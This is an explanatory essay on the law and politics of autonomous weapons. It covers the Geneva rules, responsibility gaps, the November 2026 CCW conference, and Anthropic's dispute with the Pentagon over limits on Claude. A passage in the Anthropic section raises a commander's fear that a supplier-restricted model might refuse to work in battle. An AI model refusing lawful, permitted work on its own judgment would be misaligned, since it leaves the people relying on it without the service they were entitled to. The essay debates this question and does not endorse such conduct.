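The rules that matter most for autonomous weapons are distinction, proportionality and precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail. The United States and Israel are not parties to this treaty, but both accept the core of these rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Suppose an officer wants to send a drone along 20 kilometres of road to find and destroy a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Under the rule of distinction, the officer may attack only fighters and military objects, and must presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. The drone works from a description, so the officer has to know what else on the road fits it. If crane lorries use the road and the classifier often confuses them with launchers, the officer can't reasonably claim to be aiming at a launcher. Someone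 also has to express "doubt" as a number by setting the classifier score at which the drone attacks, and no treaty specifies one. If that score is 0.6, the drone will attack some objects that its own software rates as quite likely to be something else.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot can weigh the two on seeing the truck, but the officer has to do so before launch, without knowing where the drone will find the truck. Suppose the truck is equally likely to be on any of ten stretches of road. Nine are empty, and 20 people are waiting at a bus stop on the tenth. On average the officer should expect two civilian deaths, which may be lawful if the launcher is shelling a town. But the strike will kill either nobody or 20 people, and killing 20 may well be excessive. A pilot would wait until the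 truck had passed the bus stop. The officer can get much the same result only by excluding that stretch from the search area.

The rule on precautions covers the time before and during the attack. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and the moment that put the fewest civilians at risk, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Nobody can call off an attack by a drone that has no radio link. An army could answer that jamming made this impossible and that the law requires only what is feasible. That is a good answer unless the army had another suitable weapon, such as a fibre-optic drone that could reach the same road.

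Additional Protocol I also requires states to check whether each new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. Software updates can change what a drone targets, so an army that reviews it only once may use a version its lawyers never examined.

### A death nobody intended

Suppose the officer leaves out the bus stop and launches the drone, which mistakes a fire engine for the launcher and kills its driver. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be blamed for such a death. The programmers warned the army that the software makes mistakes. The officer didn't choose the fire engine and couldn't have predicted the drone's error. Punishing the drone would be pointless. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible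 for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the laws of war, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that a person who decides to use such a weapon remains responsible for that decision, even if software picks the target. An investigator would therefore examine what the officer knew about the software's mistakes and about the traffic. If the officer knew that fire engines were using the road and launched anyway, not wanting to hit one is a weak defence. People already judge artillery commanders this way, even though a commander who shells a crowded market doesn't choose the individual victims either.

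Schmitt's reply works well for careless launches. It is less useful if the officer checked the road, relied on honest test results and was unlucky. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness. A reasonable mistake is not a crime, whether a soldier or a machine makes it. The driver's family might then find that nobody is guilty, but the same could have happened after an ordinary bombing.

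Autonomous weapons do widen one kind of gap in responsibility. Suppose each drone launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a civilian by mistake, and an army makes 3,000 launches a year. The officer responsible for a single launch can truthfully say that a death was very unlikely. But the chance of at least one such death in a year is about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the ministry that bought the drones can't say the same. The people who accepted that error rate are therefore mostly responsible for the pattern of deaths, and a trial of one officer would not hold them to account.

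Existing rules on superiors don't fill this gap. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but as Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A state must make reparation when its forces break the laws of war, even if no court can establish which soldier was at fault. But it has no such duty after a lawful accident, so a victim's family may depend on a voluntary payment.

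The ICRC agrees with Schmitt about whom the law binds. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds, who says that the commander remains accountable and that nobody can hold a machine to account. In practice the harder problem may be finding out who launched the weapon, as after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, and Schmitt's theory can't help prosecutors do that.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

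The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, the group of experts that has discussed these weapons for years will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

States argued for hours over a few words. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that, according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, some refused to "negotiate" an instrument and would agree only to "elaborate" one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts have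 therefore progressed from parts of a text to a whole one, but states have again postponed deciding its legal force.

| Participant | Aim at the conference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating a binding protocol | The laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting |
| United States | Five years of talks on a non-binding agreement | International law already governs warfare |
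| Russia | Avoid a commitment to binding rules | Existing law applies, and states must weigh humanitarian concerns against defence |
| ICRC | Binding rules, drafted within a year | Existing law leaves specific risks uncovered |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A binding treaty as soon as possible | Delay puts civilians at risk while the technology spreads |

Thöni had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The final deal kept the two years but dropped the promise that the result would be binding. It is closest to what Britain, France and Germany wanted. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the three countries proposed negotiations that would leave the legal force of the result open.

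Supporters of binding rules were in a clear majority. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Worldwide, the campaign counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. These numbers matter little because the forum works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. Russia also slowed the talks with procedural objections, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

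Thöni called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was disappointing but could have been much worse. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

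### Why states disagree about a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel all argue that existing law is enough. They are right that it contains no exception for machines. An army that sends a drone to kill civilians is already breaking the law, so NPR goes too far when it writes that these weapons will remain unregulated for at least two years. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so a government might fear being restricted while an enemy is not.

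This argument's weak point is that the existing rules leave a lot open. They don't specify how well an officer must be able to foresee a drone's targets, how long a search may last or whether an army may use a weapon that nobody can call off. Two armies could send the same type of drone into the same city and both sincerely claim to have taken every feasible precaution. A court might eventually settle such points, but probably only after many deaths, and few such cases reach court. The United States has written extra rules for its own forces, which suggests that it finds the general ones too vague to use, even if it doesn't want other countries to turn such rules into law.

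The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a two-tier treaty. States would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For the rest, they would limit the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use. The paper argues that clear rules would also help developers avoid expensive redesigns. UN human rights chief Volker Türk wants similar bans, and would include weapons that target people in practice even if their designers didn't intend them to.

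The ICRC also makes a moral argument. Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies is a "moral red line", and that better technology can't fix this. Someone who accepts that argument would reject a drone even if experiments showed that it made fewer mistakes than any soldier, though people who care only about the number of wrongful deaths would want to use it.

However, the moral argument does not fully fit the ICRC's own proposal, which would allow some autonomous attacks on military objects. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, so a drone that selects a tank by itself also determines whether those people die. The ICRC can reply that a soldier may surrender while a tank remains a military object, but that is mostly an argument about the risk of mistakes.

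The ICRC cites the CCW's own ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early, because states agreed to it in 1995, before such weapons became widespread. The ban is also encouraging on dual use, since it covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but not range-finders or surgical lasers. But armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas Ukraine and Russia both hope that autonomous drones will overcome jamming and save soldiers. Inspectors may also find it easier to recognise a blinding laser than a drone with one extra program.

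Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to leave the CCW and start a separate process, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) did. The UN General Assembly can also act without consensus, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But the countries with the most of these weapons may stay out of a new treaty, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier ones. Members can also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to withdraw from the mine ban.

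A treaty without the major powers could still stop its members from buying the banned weapons, and it would give companies that sell to those members a reason to design within its limits. It would do little to stop a Russian drone flying towards a Ukrainian city. Within the CCW, however, the countries that want to avoid restrictions have two more years to weaken the text. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC still considered the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The conference's outcome makes that judgement harder to defend.

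### What governments require of their own forces

Even voluntary promises have lost support. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The declaration had no legal force, but the United States and China declined to sign it. The United States had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears falling behind if it accepts them alone.

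The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, so a drone that hunts people in a city could in principle pass the review if officials believed that it would work and that commanders could use it lawfully.

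The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, which has asked only to be told of any change within 30 days. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered faster adoption and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. The strategy did not change the rules on human judgement, but it removed limits that suppliers might have added.

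China's position is less strict than it appears because of how it defines the weapons it would ban. In 2018, its government announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it described "unacceptable" weapons by five features: they are lethal, operate without any human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five to fall under the ban, hardly any will, and an army could escape the ban by adding a stop button. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna for a stop signal, but a detector whose numbers stay fixed after training doesn't learn in flight, so even that drone would probably be acceptable.

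Ukraine signed the declaration in A Coruña. It officially denies that it fields autonomous weapons, but it has tested them in occupied Crimea. The denial is consistent with the tests if testing doesn't count as fielding, but a test on occupied territory can kill people just as a deployment can.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks through a partnership with Palantir. The dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After Hegseth's January strategy, the Pentagon insisted on permission for every lawful use.

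Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Governments normally reserve that label for suppliers an enemy might use for spying or sabotage, and it can bar other contractors from using their products in defence work. The war with Iran began the next day, when Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

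Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might even prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. With surveillance, he feared that the models would work too well. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.

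The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. This objection has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and a firm that sells aircraft doesn't approve each mission. Soldiers might also find during an emergency that a contract forbids something nobody had considered when signing it.

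But if the Pentagon truly had no wish to do either thing, it would have lost little by agreeing not to. Its refusal makes sense if it expected to change its mind, or if it cared mainly about the precedent. Anthropic wasn't trying to stop the Pentagon from buying a different model for these uses, and a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally end the contract. The supply-chain label went further than ending the contract. Anthropic challenged the label in March, in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

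The courts ruled differently on the two designations. A federal court in California blocked one in March and in August found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). Both judgments can be in force at once because they concern different laws.

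The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's own systems, but the company still trains each new version and decides how it responds to requests. An engineer worried about misuse may regard that influence as a safeguard, while a commander who depends on the model in battle may fear that it will refuse to work. Both can be right, since a model that its maker can restrict is safer from misuse but less dependable in battle.

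### Control by commanders, states and suppliers

People on both sides of the dispute talked about keeping control of AI, but they meant control over different things.

| Who has control | What they can decide | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where, when and against what to use a weapon in a particular attack | Change how engineers trained the software |
| State | Which weapons its forces may buy and under what rules they may use them | Watch every attack |
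| Supplier | What a model can do, who may have it and on what terms | See most classified uses, or check a target |

More control for a commander, a government or an AI company doesn't mean more for the others. The Pentagon could free itself from all its suppliers' limits and use that freedom to buy drones that no commander can recall. Anthropic could keep Claude out of every autonomous weapon while officers using another company's software approve targets in 20 seconds. The laws of war mainly concern control by commanders and states, and a contract can't transfer the duties those laws impose to a software company.

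A supplier is also badly placed to judge individual attacks, because it can't know whether a particular building is a barracks. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's part in the Minab strike illustrates this. But a company can reasonably know that its model is too unreliable for a whole class of uses, and Anthropic asked for that kind of limit.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It announced much the same limits, with no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract wording it published lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so using the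 models to direct a weapon that passed the Pentagon's review might not break this clause. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

| Company | Reported terms | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance; the Pentagon refused | The company's written limits would have applied |
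| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and Pentagon policy | Mostly the Pentagon, though OpenAI runs its own safeguards |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement that the AI is not meant for either use without suitable human oversight | The Pentagon |
| xAI | All lawful uses | The Pentagon |

Axios reported xAI's terms in February 2026. In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement gives the company no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

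OpenAI's strongest safeguard may be technical. Its agreement provides for models to run in data centres, not on drones or other equipment at the front. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre, so this arrangement keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that nobody can recall, however lawyers read the contract. The models could still be used earlier, to help choose targets.

When one company refuses, the work mostly goes to others. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested, and other companies continued the work. Eight years later, Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon somewhat and the Pentagon lost a model it valued, but OpenAI had signed by the end of the day. Refusal would have more effect if every leading company set the same limits, but competition for large contracts discourages this. Even then, the Pentagon could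 run an open-weight model on its own computers.
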